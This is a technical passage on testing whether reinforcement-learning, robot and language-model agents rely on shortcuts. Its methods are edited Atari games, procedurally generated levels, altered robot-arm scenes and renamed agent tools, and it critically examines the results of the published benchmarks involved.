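A relation can also hold simply because of how the program works. If a chess engine always redraws the board from the point of view of the player to move, swapping the two sides gives its network the same input, so the values will match however badly it plays. The relation for "Don't pick the apple" is weak in a different way, because it requires only a sufficiently different movement, and a robot that knocks the apple off the table can pass.

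Testers can measure a relation's strength by trying it on policies they have deliberately damaged. For the robot in the key-and-door grid, they might build one version that can't see the key, one that can't see the door and one that ignores both. Painting a wall is unlikely to expose any of them. Moving the key should expose the first and third, but a robot that can't see the door could still pass by fetching the key, so testers also need to move the door.

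## Editing the variables of Atari games

Atari games are the most widely used test of game-playing agents. Researchers usually run them in the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that imitates the original console and gives access to its memory. The games' source code is proprietary, so a tester can't simply rewrite a rule, but a tester who knows which memory cell holds a variable can overwrite that variable while the game runs.

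### Holding a paddle still in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The agent controls the right-hand paddle and the game controls the left. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, describe a variant in which the left-hand paddle stands still after hitting the ball and moves again once the agent has returned it. At each step, their program does the following:

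1. It reads the ball's position from memory and compares it with the position one step earlier.
2. If the ball is moving towards the agent, it overwrites the height of the opponent's paddle with the height at which that paddle last touched the ball.
3. If the ball is moving away from the agent, it changes nothing, and the opponent plays as usual.

The game stores the vertical position of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. If the tester changes cell 50, the game overwrites the new value at the next step without using it, so the tester can move the paddle only by changing cell 21.

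The researchers trained agents on ordinary Pong with PPO, a standard method for learning a policy by trial and error. These agents won by 16.0 points on average. In the edited game, they lost by 12.6 and a random player lost by 20.1. Agents trained on the edited game from the start won it by 18.1, so the edit had not made the game harder to win.

### Why the agents missed the ball

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the reason in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* by training agents whose decisions a person can read. Their program lists the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as vertical distance. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, then picks the action. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

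The game moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide. When the opponent's paddle stands still, it no longer follows the ball, so an agent that lines up with the paddle misses.

The researchers also made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. Agents trained on ordinary Pong, including neural networks that take only the screen as input, fell to about the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These played both the ordinary game and the invisible version well, so an agent can win without seeing its opponent.

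Holding the opponent's paddle still is more informative than removing it. A screen with only one paddle never occurs in training, so a network might fail just because the image is unfamiliar. If the paddle is held still, each frame still contains two paddles and a ball in ordinary places, and only their combination is unusual.

Before making these edits, Delfosse and colleagues examined importance maps, also known as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to be using everything that matters. But these maps do not show how the network uses each part. A network that aims for the opponent's paddle and gives little weight to the ball could produce the same map.

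Researchers had used edited games to check such interpretations before. Witty and colleagues tested how well trained agents generalise, and Atrey and colleagues (2020) tested claims that others had drawn from saliency maps. Both studies came from a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that also worked on Toybox, a set of Atari games rewritten for experiments. Because the researchers wrote the code themselves, they did not have to search for memory cells, but they had to check that their copies matched the originals. In *System Design for Digital Experimentation and Explanation Generation*, Tosch (2020) used Toybox versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders to test claims about agents' behaviour, and some of the claims failed.

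### Making games easier on purpose

An agent may do worse after an edit because the game has become harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by choosing mainly simplifications, which they define as edits that don't lower human performance. For example, they stopped all the cars in Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road.

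They tested six types of agent that learn from screen images. Four (DQN, C51, MDQN and i-DQN) estimate the value of each action, while PPO and IMPALA learn a policy directly. They also tested object-centred agents, which receive the outlines or positions of objects instead of the full image. Most agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, though some object-centred ones had trained for only 40 million.

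The tests covered 17 games with one to four variants each. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, ten with each of three random seeds. Blüml and colleagues measured the change in performance as

[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the agent's score in the original game, R is a random player's score, and M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the edited game. A change of −100% means that the agent does no better than random play.

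Every type of agent did worse overall on the edited games. IMPALA, the strongest image-based agent, still had a higher average on the edited games than expert human players, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. The table gives average scores before and after the edit for eight of these games.

| Game | Edit | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
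| Pong | Opponent's paddle stands still | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | Cars stop | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing | Player turns red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts disappear | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
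| Bowling | Only the top two pins stand | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Asterix | Different player character | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |

Object-centred agents coped well with colour changes. In Boxing, an agent that saw only the outlines of objects scored 96 both before and after the player turned red. Its input contains no colour, so this result comes from its design rather than from learning. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance, and in Kangaroo every object-centred agent scored 0 once the hazards were gone. Agents based on decision trees were the most robust, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

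### How people coped

For the human study, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and assigned each of them one of 15 games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played an edited version for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 games. They fell by about a third in Ms Pac-Man and slightly in Bank Heist, where the edit replaced two banks with police cars that chase the player.

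The study's published counts are not fully consistent. It reports that 160 people completed the experiment and that 128 remained after exclusions, but the main results refer to 134. It gives the number of variants as 30 in one place and 32 in another, and the full table of scores lists 32.

These results support the claim that the edited games are not too hard, but less strongly than the averages suggest. Everyone played the edited version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Players also received a page of instructions describing what had changed (for Freeway, "All cars are stopped"), while the agents had to discover it. A third group that played the original game again in the last session would have shown how much scores rise with practice alone.

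The groups were also small, with as few as eight people per game. In Amidar, people's average score rose from 115 to 360, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (46 to 220 and 52 to 930). In Pong, people lost badly in both versions, so their scores are weak evidence of how hard the edited game is for a skilled player. In Asterix, the score of a player acting at random rose from 219 to 2,063. The edit seems to have made each object worth more points, which would explain much of the fifteenfold rise in people's scores.

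Training new agents on the edited game is a useful second check because it does not depend on how well people play. The *HackAtari* study by Delfosse and colleagues includes this comparison for PPO. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Game and edit | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on edited | Trained and tested on edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
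| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Ms Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no hazards | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first five games, the same learning method does well when trained on the edited version, so the drop can't be because the edited games are too hard. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, it learns nothing from the edited version. The edited versions of these two games are easier for people, who can see that they should climb to the top. But a random player scores 0 in both, so an agent that starts with random actions finds no reward to learn from.

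### From a lower score to a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This claim is about why scores fall, so it needs more evidence than the claim that the agents play badly. In Freeway, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 when the cars stopped, while people averaged 35.8. The human score shows that a much better result was possible, so DQN's policy has a fault. But it does not identify the cue DQN was using, if there was one.

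A network may also fail because its input is unlike its training data. When the researchers changed the colours in River Raid, a game about flying a jet along a river, but kept the rules the same, PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 of a random player. PPO may have learned to fly the jet sensibly but been unable to recognise the river in its new colours. It may instead have learned to treat a particular colour as the signal to turn. The score is consistent with both explanations.

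Some edits remove the agent's main source of points. Delfosse and colleagues found that in the original Kangaroo, an agent can earn more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys than by climbing up to rescue the baby kangaroo. Without monkeys, an agent that plays this way has nothing to punch. The problem is that the reward did not match what the game's designers wanted. The agent had not mistaken one feature of the game for another, since punching monkeys did earn the points it trained on. Similarly, an agent that earned its points in Seaquest by shooting enemies has no targets once the enemies are removed.

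The edits also differ greatly in size, so it is hard to compare the drops they cause. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel is barely noticeable, while a new maze in Ms Pac-Man changes almost every decision about where to go. After the one-pixel shift, PPO's average score rose slightly, from 1,406 to 1,533, but DQN's fell from 4,173 to 1,314. A three-pixel shift lowered DQN's score to 475, so DQN evidently depends on the exact positions of things on the screen.

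People's scores also fell in the new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, since most had begun to do worse before the maze changed. They also suggest that people may have learned a safe route that no longer worked. If so, people overfit too, though much less than most of the agents. In the smaller user study in *HackAtari*, people's average score rose in the new maze, from 4,592 to 6,149. But that study had as few as three people per game, and their scores varied widely, so its result is inconclusive.

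The researchers' measure of change can also show a loss when the raw score didn't fall. IMPALA's ten large drops include Bowling, where its score rose from 45 to 62. A random player's score rose further, from 63 to 90, so IMPALA went from 18 points below random play to 28 points below it, a loss of 57% under the formula. A percentage of a negative number is hard to interpret, and it would be clearer to report that IMPALA scored lower than a random player in both versions.

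In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) warn that not every edit is a meaningful test, because some change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. They rewrote more than 45 Atari games and labelled each edit with its type and expected effect. When they trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games, most edits again lowered the agents' scores.

The evidence for a shortcut is much stronger in Pong than in the other games. The decision tree showed which cue one agent used, and the researchers measured how closely that cue followed the ball. The edit broke this link without producing strange images, and agents trained without the cue could still play. For the neural networks, the shortcut is inferred from the same pattern of failure, and it does not apply equally to every agent. IMPALA's score in Pong fell only from 9 to 6 when the opponent stood still, so it cannot have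 relied on the opponent's paddle nearly as much as PPO did.

### Editing a single step

A more direct test would change one variable at a single moment and look at the agent's next action. Suppose the ball is moving towards the agent and is level with both paddles. The tester saves the game, raises the opponent's paddle by 20 pixels and reads the probabilities the policy assigns to its actions. The tester then restores the saved game and raises the ball instead. An agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle should respond differently to the two changes.

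| Edit | Agent that follows the ball | Agent that follows the opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays | Stays |
| Raise the opponent's paddle | Stays | Moves up |
| Raise the ball | Moves up | Stays |
| Raise both | Moves up | Moves up |

This test would help show whether an agent fails because it relies on a shortcut or because the image is unfamiliar. Confusion from an unusual image wouldn't explain why the agent moves in the same direction as the opponent's paddle. If the agent moves up when that paddle goes up and down when it goes down, in many saved states, the paddle's height is influencing its actions. The final score can't provide this evidence, because the agent loses the point whatever made it miss the ball.

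Atari agents usually see four successive frames at once, so a tester who moves a paddle must shift it by the same amount in all four, or the paddle will seem to jump between frames.

The same approach would test the claim in *HackAtari* that agents in Ms Pac-Man follow a remembered pattern and have not learned to navigate. The tester could close one corridor just ahead of the agent. An agent that has memorised its route should keep pushing against the new wall, while one that can navigate should turn. Editing the console's memory may not be enough for this, because some features, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo, are fixed in the original program and not stored in memory. In *JAXtari*, a tester can move the ladders and change variables between any two steps. But the rewritten games differ slightly from the originals, so agents can't simply transfer between them and the tester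 has to train new ones.

An agent might rely slightly on the position of the opponent's paddle and still reach every ball. To measure how much this shortcut harms the agent's performance, the tester would need to run each branch until the ball reaches the agent's side.

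## Procedurally generated variants

Someone has to edit an Atari game to make a new version of it. Many other environments come with a generator, a program that builds a different level from each seed, so a tester can make thousands of variants with almost no effort. But two generated levels usually differ in many ways at once, so they form a minimal pair only if the tester controls what the generator changes.

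### Families of environments

A contextual Markov decision process is a family of environments that have the same actions and general structure but differ in their details. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it by splitting each state into two parts. One part changes during the episode. The environment draws the other part, the context c, at the start and then keeps it fixed. The context can affect the starting state, the transitions and the rewards, so each context has its own decision process

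M_c = (S, A, P_c, R_c, ρ_c),

where ρ_c is the distribution of starting states. In the DoorKey grid, the context includes the positions of the walls and door, the key's starting cell and all the colours. *Explore-Go* (2024) gives MiniGrid and Procgen, a suite of generated arcade games, as examples of such families. A seed is a short name for a context, because the generator turns it into all these details.

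Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review research on whether policies work in new situations without further training. The usual experiment trains a policy on one set of contexts, C_train, and tests it on another, C_test. If V_c(π) is the policy's expected return in context c, the generalisation gap is

gap = average of V_c(π) over C_train − average of V_c(π) over C_test.

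### What new levels measure

Procgen, which includes the platform game CoinRun, dates from 2019. Langosco and colleagues recount that its designers had noted that agents often overfit to the environment they train in. An agent that trains on a few levels can memorise sequences of actions that work only there. Testing the agent on new levels from the same generator exposes this. In CoinRun, the only reward is 10 for getting the coin. If an agent gets the coin in 95% of its training levels and 80% of new ones, its average returns are 9.5 and 8, a gap of 1.5.

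A small gap in performance between the old and new levels shows that the agent has learned something that works across the generator's levels. It doesn't show what the agent has learned, because the new levels share every regularity of the old ones. If the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, an agent that runs right and ignores the coin does equally well on both sets.

A fresh seed doesn't help find the cause of a failure either. Suppose the agent solves level 41 and fails level 42. Neighbouring seeds produce levels that are no more alike than those from distant seeds, so the platforms, enemies and pits are all different, and any of them could have caused the failure.

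### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues changed the regularity itself by putting CoinRun's coin in random places, and their agents mostly ran past it.

The share of coins collected barely shows this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a coin often lies on the way. Without the baseline, the trained agent's result could be mistaken for mediocre coin-seeking. The 3.63-point difference may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

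Langosco and colleagues accounted for this by also counting how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see. They separated failures where the agent died or got stuck from those where it reached the end without the coin. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

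The training return could not have warned anyone. Suppose two agents survive every level, one seeking the coin and the other running right, and the second picks up 59% of randomly placed coins on its way. If a share q of the training levels have random coins, their average returns differ by

10 × q × (1 − 0.59).

With no random coins, the difference is zero however long training lasts. With 2% random coins, it is 0.08 out of 10, which a person watching the average return would hardly notice. Agents still improved with 2% random coins, so training can respond to a difference this small. Higher shares further reduced the number of missed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level.

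The amount of variation needed depends on the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse through a maze to cheese in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training helped, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Two further edits showed more about what the agents had learned than a falling score would. In one experiment, the researchers made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level permeable. The agent ran on through it in all 114 cases, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "move to the wall". However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned something different. In the other experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow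 line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so they were following colour more than shape.

### Getting pairs from a generator

The simplest way to make a pair, keeping the seed and changing one setting such as the key's position, can also change much else in the environment. Suppose the DoorKey generator places the key, then the box, then the robot, and draws again whenever a cell is occupied. If the key moves to the cell where the box would have gone, the generator draws a new cell for the box. That uses an extra random number, so the robot's starting cell changes too.

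Giving each object its own stream of random numbers keeps the robot in place, but the box still has to move. It is safer to generate the whole level first and edit it afterwards:

1. Generate a level and save every feature as an explicit value.
2. Change one value and leave the rest alone.
3. Check that the edited level is legal and solvable. If it isn't, choose another value or discard the pair.
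4. Run the agent on both levels, using the same random numbers for the same events during play.

Discarding pairs limits the conclusion to layouts that allow both versions. If a narrow corridor leaves nowhere else to put the key, the test doesn't measure behavior in narrow corridors. Several edited versions of the same layout also form a cluster, so they don't count as independent tests.

Some benchmarks already expose their settings. *CARL* (2021) provides familiar control tasks and games whose context features have stated bounds and sampling distributions. In pole balancing, a context feature could be the pole's length or the strength of gravity. *Contextualize Me* (2022) reports that 99% of the 145 features in a later version of CARL affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. Changing the dynamics can change the best action and the best possible return, so almost none of these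 features can support an invariance test without further argument.

The tester also has to decide whether the agent sees the context. An agent that can't see the gravity setting has to infer it from how things move, so its first action can't depend on the setting. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that showing agents the context did not always help in earlier experiments.

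### Changing one factor or several

A one-factor sweep varies one setting over a range and keeps the others fixed. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) ran one on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, by moving the object that the arm had to pick up. The paper compared its own policy with π0.5, a widely used one, in 200 episodes at each distance.

| Object moved by | π0.5 succeeds | RageVLA succeeds |
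|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

A test at 7 cm alone would have made the two policies look similar. RageVLA's sudden drop at 35 cm is mostly because the object was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other five, it succeeded 83% of the time. The policies' training also differed, as Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA on scenes in which they had moved every object, while π0.5 had learned from LIBERO's original demonstrations.

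A sweep can't detect an interaction, which occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. Detecting one requires a factorial design, which tests combinations of settings. Singh and Kanjilal's other experiments include a clear example. RageVLA receives camera images and a list of the objects in view, with positions that a separate network works out from the images. The researchers removed this list both in the original layouts and in layouts where objects had swapped places.

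| | With object list | Without object list |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Objects swapped | 96.5% | 69% |

Starting from the top left, neither change alone has any effect, so one-factor tests would suggest that neither matters. Together they cost 27.5 points. The interaction is the difference between two differences:

(69 − 96.5) − (96.5 − 96.5) = −27.5.

The policy can succeed if it has either the list or a familiar layout. Removing the list is a misleading test of what the policy normally uses. When the researchers kept the list but listed each object at another object's position, success in the original layouts fell to 21.5%, although the images were unchanged.

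Testing every combination of k two-way factors takes 2ᵏ versions. For five factors that is 32, while one-factor tests take six. This need not take more runs in total, because every run provides information about every factor. With N independent runs, each with variance σ², the estimate of one factor's average effect has variance 4σ²/N in the factorial design and 2(k + 1)σ²/N in the one-factor design, which is three times as large for five factors. An interaction between two factors is estimated as a difference between differences, which has variance 16σ²/N, so estimating it as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many runs.

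### Robot arms in altered scenes

LIBERO's standard test measures generalisation poorly because it reuses the training tasks, with barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. Two 2025 benchmarks change one factor at a time by larger amounts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven factors. The table gives success rates for four of the ten policies it tested, including two versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

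| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
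| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because nothing ensures that a camera change is the same size as a lighting change. Some camera edits were large, doubling the distance to the scene. Comparisons within a row are safer. The version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera performs much better when the main camera moves, probably because the wrist camera moves with the robot's arm.

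The layout row combines two edits. Adding irrelevant objects did little harm to several policies, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target hurt them much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually was instead of what it looked like. That fits the π0.5 sweep, although some of these failures could also have happened because the target's new position required an unfamiliar reach.

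Fei and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose for the robot, which the new demonstrations didn't vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. As in CoinRun, variety helped most when it covered the factor being tested.

They also tested factors in pairs. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75% of runs with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera. If each edit reduced success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, the rate with both would be

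97.1% × (85.75/97.1) × (57.3/97.1) ≈ 50.6%.

The actual success rate was 37.7%. For all 15 pairs of factors, the actual rate was lower than this kind of prediction, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. The size of the shortfall depends on how the prediction is calculated. Adding the two factors' separate drops in percentage points works when both are small, but for the camera and the starting pose it predicts a drop of 97.8 points, which is more than the policy's original success rate.

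*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. The table shows the benchmark's published results, averaged over its four suites of ten tasks each, and the results Singh and Kanjilal report for the smaller version of RageVLA.

| Factor changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
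| Objects' appearance | 93% | 91% | 96% | 72% |
| Objects' positions | 0% | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| Wording of instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% | 86% |

An average over all five rows would hide which changes cause a policy to fail. A policy that repeats its training movements can score well when only the wording or an object's colour changes, but it fails when an object moves. RageVLA scores lower than the other three policies when the objects' appearance changes, and its training never varied their colours or textures.

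### When the instruction changes

High scores after rewording could mean that a policy understands paraphrases or that it ignores the instruction. Fei and colleagues distinguished the two by deleting the instruction. On the suite in which the arm puts groceries in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it. When they asked for a different item in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original item. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and saw nearly the same movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also gave policies new, feasible instructions in familiar scenes and found that the policies tended to repeat the tasks they had learned there.

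The scene predicts the instruction in these tasks, so a policy can use it as a shortcut. One LIBERO suite lacks this shortcut because all ten of its tasks start from the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Rewording the instructions hurt OpenVLA-OFT most in this suite, where it succeeded in 53% of runs, compared with 81% to 99% in the other three. So the policy uses the instruction when the scene doesn't identify the task, but it often fails when the instruction is reworded.

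The LIBERO-PRO results for changed tasks have a more basic problem, which is that the policy never receives the new instruction. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's loader takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which the edit leaves unchanged. The usual evaluation programs therefore give the policy the old instruction but check for the new goal, so a policy that followed its instruction exactly would score zero. The same fault makes a policy pass the wording test automatically, because it never receives the paraphrase.

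Nobody has established which published scores this error affects. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent re-evaluation of π0.5 in which success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% when the policy received the new instruction. On the grocery suite, the re-evaluation found 10% success, close to the 10.8% (54 of 500 runs) that *HarnessPAI* (2026) reports. These rates are still low, so the policy has trouble with new instructions, but the problem is probably less severe than the published 1% suggests. The error doesn't affect the position results, because moving an object doesn't change the instruction.

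### Newer benchmarks

Policies have improved on both benchmarks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and, without training on the variants, 80.03% of those in LIBERO-Plus. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) averages 45% on the LIBERO-PRO position and task edits, compared with 11% for π0.5.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs each edited run with an unedited run that has the same task, seed and initial state. It applies 22 edits at three strengths to seven policies, in 93,800 runs altogether. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% on unedited runs and from 40% to 63% on edited runs.

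As motion blur increased across the three strengths, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5%, then 28.6%, then 2.2% of its unedited success rate, as expected if blur caused the failures. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at every strength. Since much stronger blur did not lower TBD-VLA's success rate further, something else in the edited runs may be responsible for the drop. Running the editing code with the strength set to zero would test this.

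Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success almost to zero, while five of the other policies kept 60% to 73% of theirs. OpenVLA-OFT therefore cannot be ignoring its instructions entirely, and it may be sensitive to their length or format even where it makes little use of their meaning.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 20 edits made during an episode to 22 made before it starts, and tests 17 policies on eight tasks. The timing of an edit changes the results. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the camera moved before the start and 60.8% when it moved partway through. When the object's destination moved instead, the policy did better with the early change (56.7%) than with the late one (29.2%). A late camera change leaves the early steps unaffected, while a late change of destination can invalidate a plan already under way.

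The benchmark also combines edits. Three of the combinations reduced the success rates of all five policies tested to between 9% and 13%, although each edit alone left them at about 70% or more. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents this as evidence that robustness to single edits does not carry over to combinations. But a policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and always failed the other seven would score 12.5%. Since all five policies scored close to that, the tester should check whether the other seven tasks were still solvable after the combined edits. Human reviewers checked 1,648 edited tasks, but applying 42 single edits to 40 tasks would already produce 1,680, so the review probably didn't include the combinations.

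Generated scenes can test language-model agents too. Singh and Kanjilal describe ASPIRE, in which a language model writes a program to control the arm, tries it on practice layouts and corrects it. ASPIRE handles moved objects and changed tasks well, and nearly perfectly with the strongest language model. In one comparison, the two most successful models needed about an hour and $12 to $18 per task. ASPIRE's scores aren't directly comparable with those above, because it used its own layouts and received depth information. Its practice layouts also vary the objects' positions, so a program that repeated one fixed movement would fail before the test began.

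## Rewording, renaming and reordering for language-model agents

A language-model agent receives its task, tool descriptions and tool results as text, and a tester can change much of that text without changing the task. If the agent has to move a customer to tomorrow's cheapest flight, the tester can reword the request, rename the booking tool, write a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", list the flights in a different order, or make one search time out. In each case the customer should end up on the same flight.

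An agent may reasonably take different steps to reach the same result. After a timeout, for example, it has to search again. A test that required identical actions would count this as a fault, so testers usually compare end states. τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, compares the final database with the one a correct agent would leave. Let v(S₀, S) be 1 if the final state S satisfies the request, given the starting state S₀, and 0 otherwise. An invariance test then requires the same v from the original and edited runs, whatever steps the agent took. Gupta (2025) calls this an action metamorphic relation in *ReliabilityBench*. In that paper's small trial (20 tasks, two older models, two runs per setting), rewording and padding the requests cut one model's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

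Comparing end states misses some faults. An agent that changes a booking without checking who is asking leaves the database in the same state as one that checks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also had a language model read the full record of each τ-bench run and look for violations of this kind.

### Renaming the tools

Developers often train an agent by fine-tuning a language model on recordings of a stronger model doing the same kind of task. Because the recordings contain the benchmark's own tool names, the trained model would earn the same score on the original benchmark whether it had learned what each tool does or only which words tend to come next. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by renaming the tools, a method they call PIPE.

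A program between the agent and the environment replaces the tool names in everything the agent reads and translates the agent's calls back before the environment receives them, so the tasks and the tools' effects stay the same. One version uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other uses meaningless symbols, such as "z2". The agent still gets a description of what each tool does. If it uses an original name, the program rejects the call with an error message.

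Gu and colleagues applied this to 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. The largest drops came in AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of the models in the table, the AgentLM models and Agent-FLAN were trained on AgentBench recordings. The three GPT models are included to check whether renaming makes the task harder for all models.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
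|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-13B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 did better with the new names, so an agent can shop with them. But GPT-5-mini's score fell almost to zero with symbols, and in AgentGym's version of WebShop it fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either kind of new name. So fine-tuning on recordings is not the only reason a model might fail after a renaming.

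The GPT models are also an imperfect control for AgentLM, because AgentLM is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, a 2023 model that might have handled unfamiliar names poorly even before the fine-tuning. The AgentGym experiments avoid this problem, because Gu and colleagues fine-tuned newer models themselves and tested each one before and after. In the table below, the "renamed" columns average the scores for synonyms and symbols.

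| Environment | Model | Before, original | Before, renamed | After, original | After, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma3-4B | 7.5 | 6.0 | 30.5 | 7.5 |
| SciWorld | Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| SciWorld | Gemma3-4B | 48.3 | 41.8 | 82.2 | 52.1 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| WebShop | Gemma3-4B | 28.3 | 13.8 | 85.8 | 62.8 |

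In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points with the original names but only 10 with new ones, so about 60% of the gain depended on the names. In ALFWorld's household tasks, training raised the model's score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 12.5 with new ones. In WebShop, the model kept nearly all of its gain with new names, so the collapse of the AgentLM models is an extreme case, even for online shopping.

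Records of individual runs show that the trained agents failed by continuing to use old names. In one WebShop run, the agent tried to click on a colour, the environment replied that it should use "press", and the agent tried to click again. In SciWorld, Gemma3-4B used old names 13 to 14 times per task after training, compared with less than 0.2 times before.

SQLGym, where agents write database queries, is an exception. Its "tool name" is "sql", the label that conventionally marks a block of SQL code. When the researchers changed it to "query", Gemma3-4B still used the old label about seven times per task, even without fine-tuning. The model had presumably seen that label often in ordinary programming text, so general training can also tie a model to an interface.

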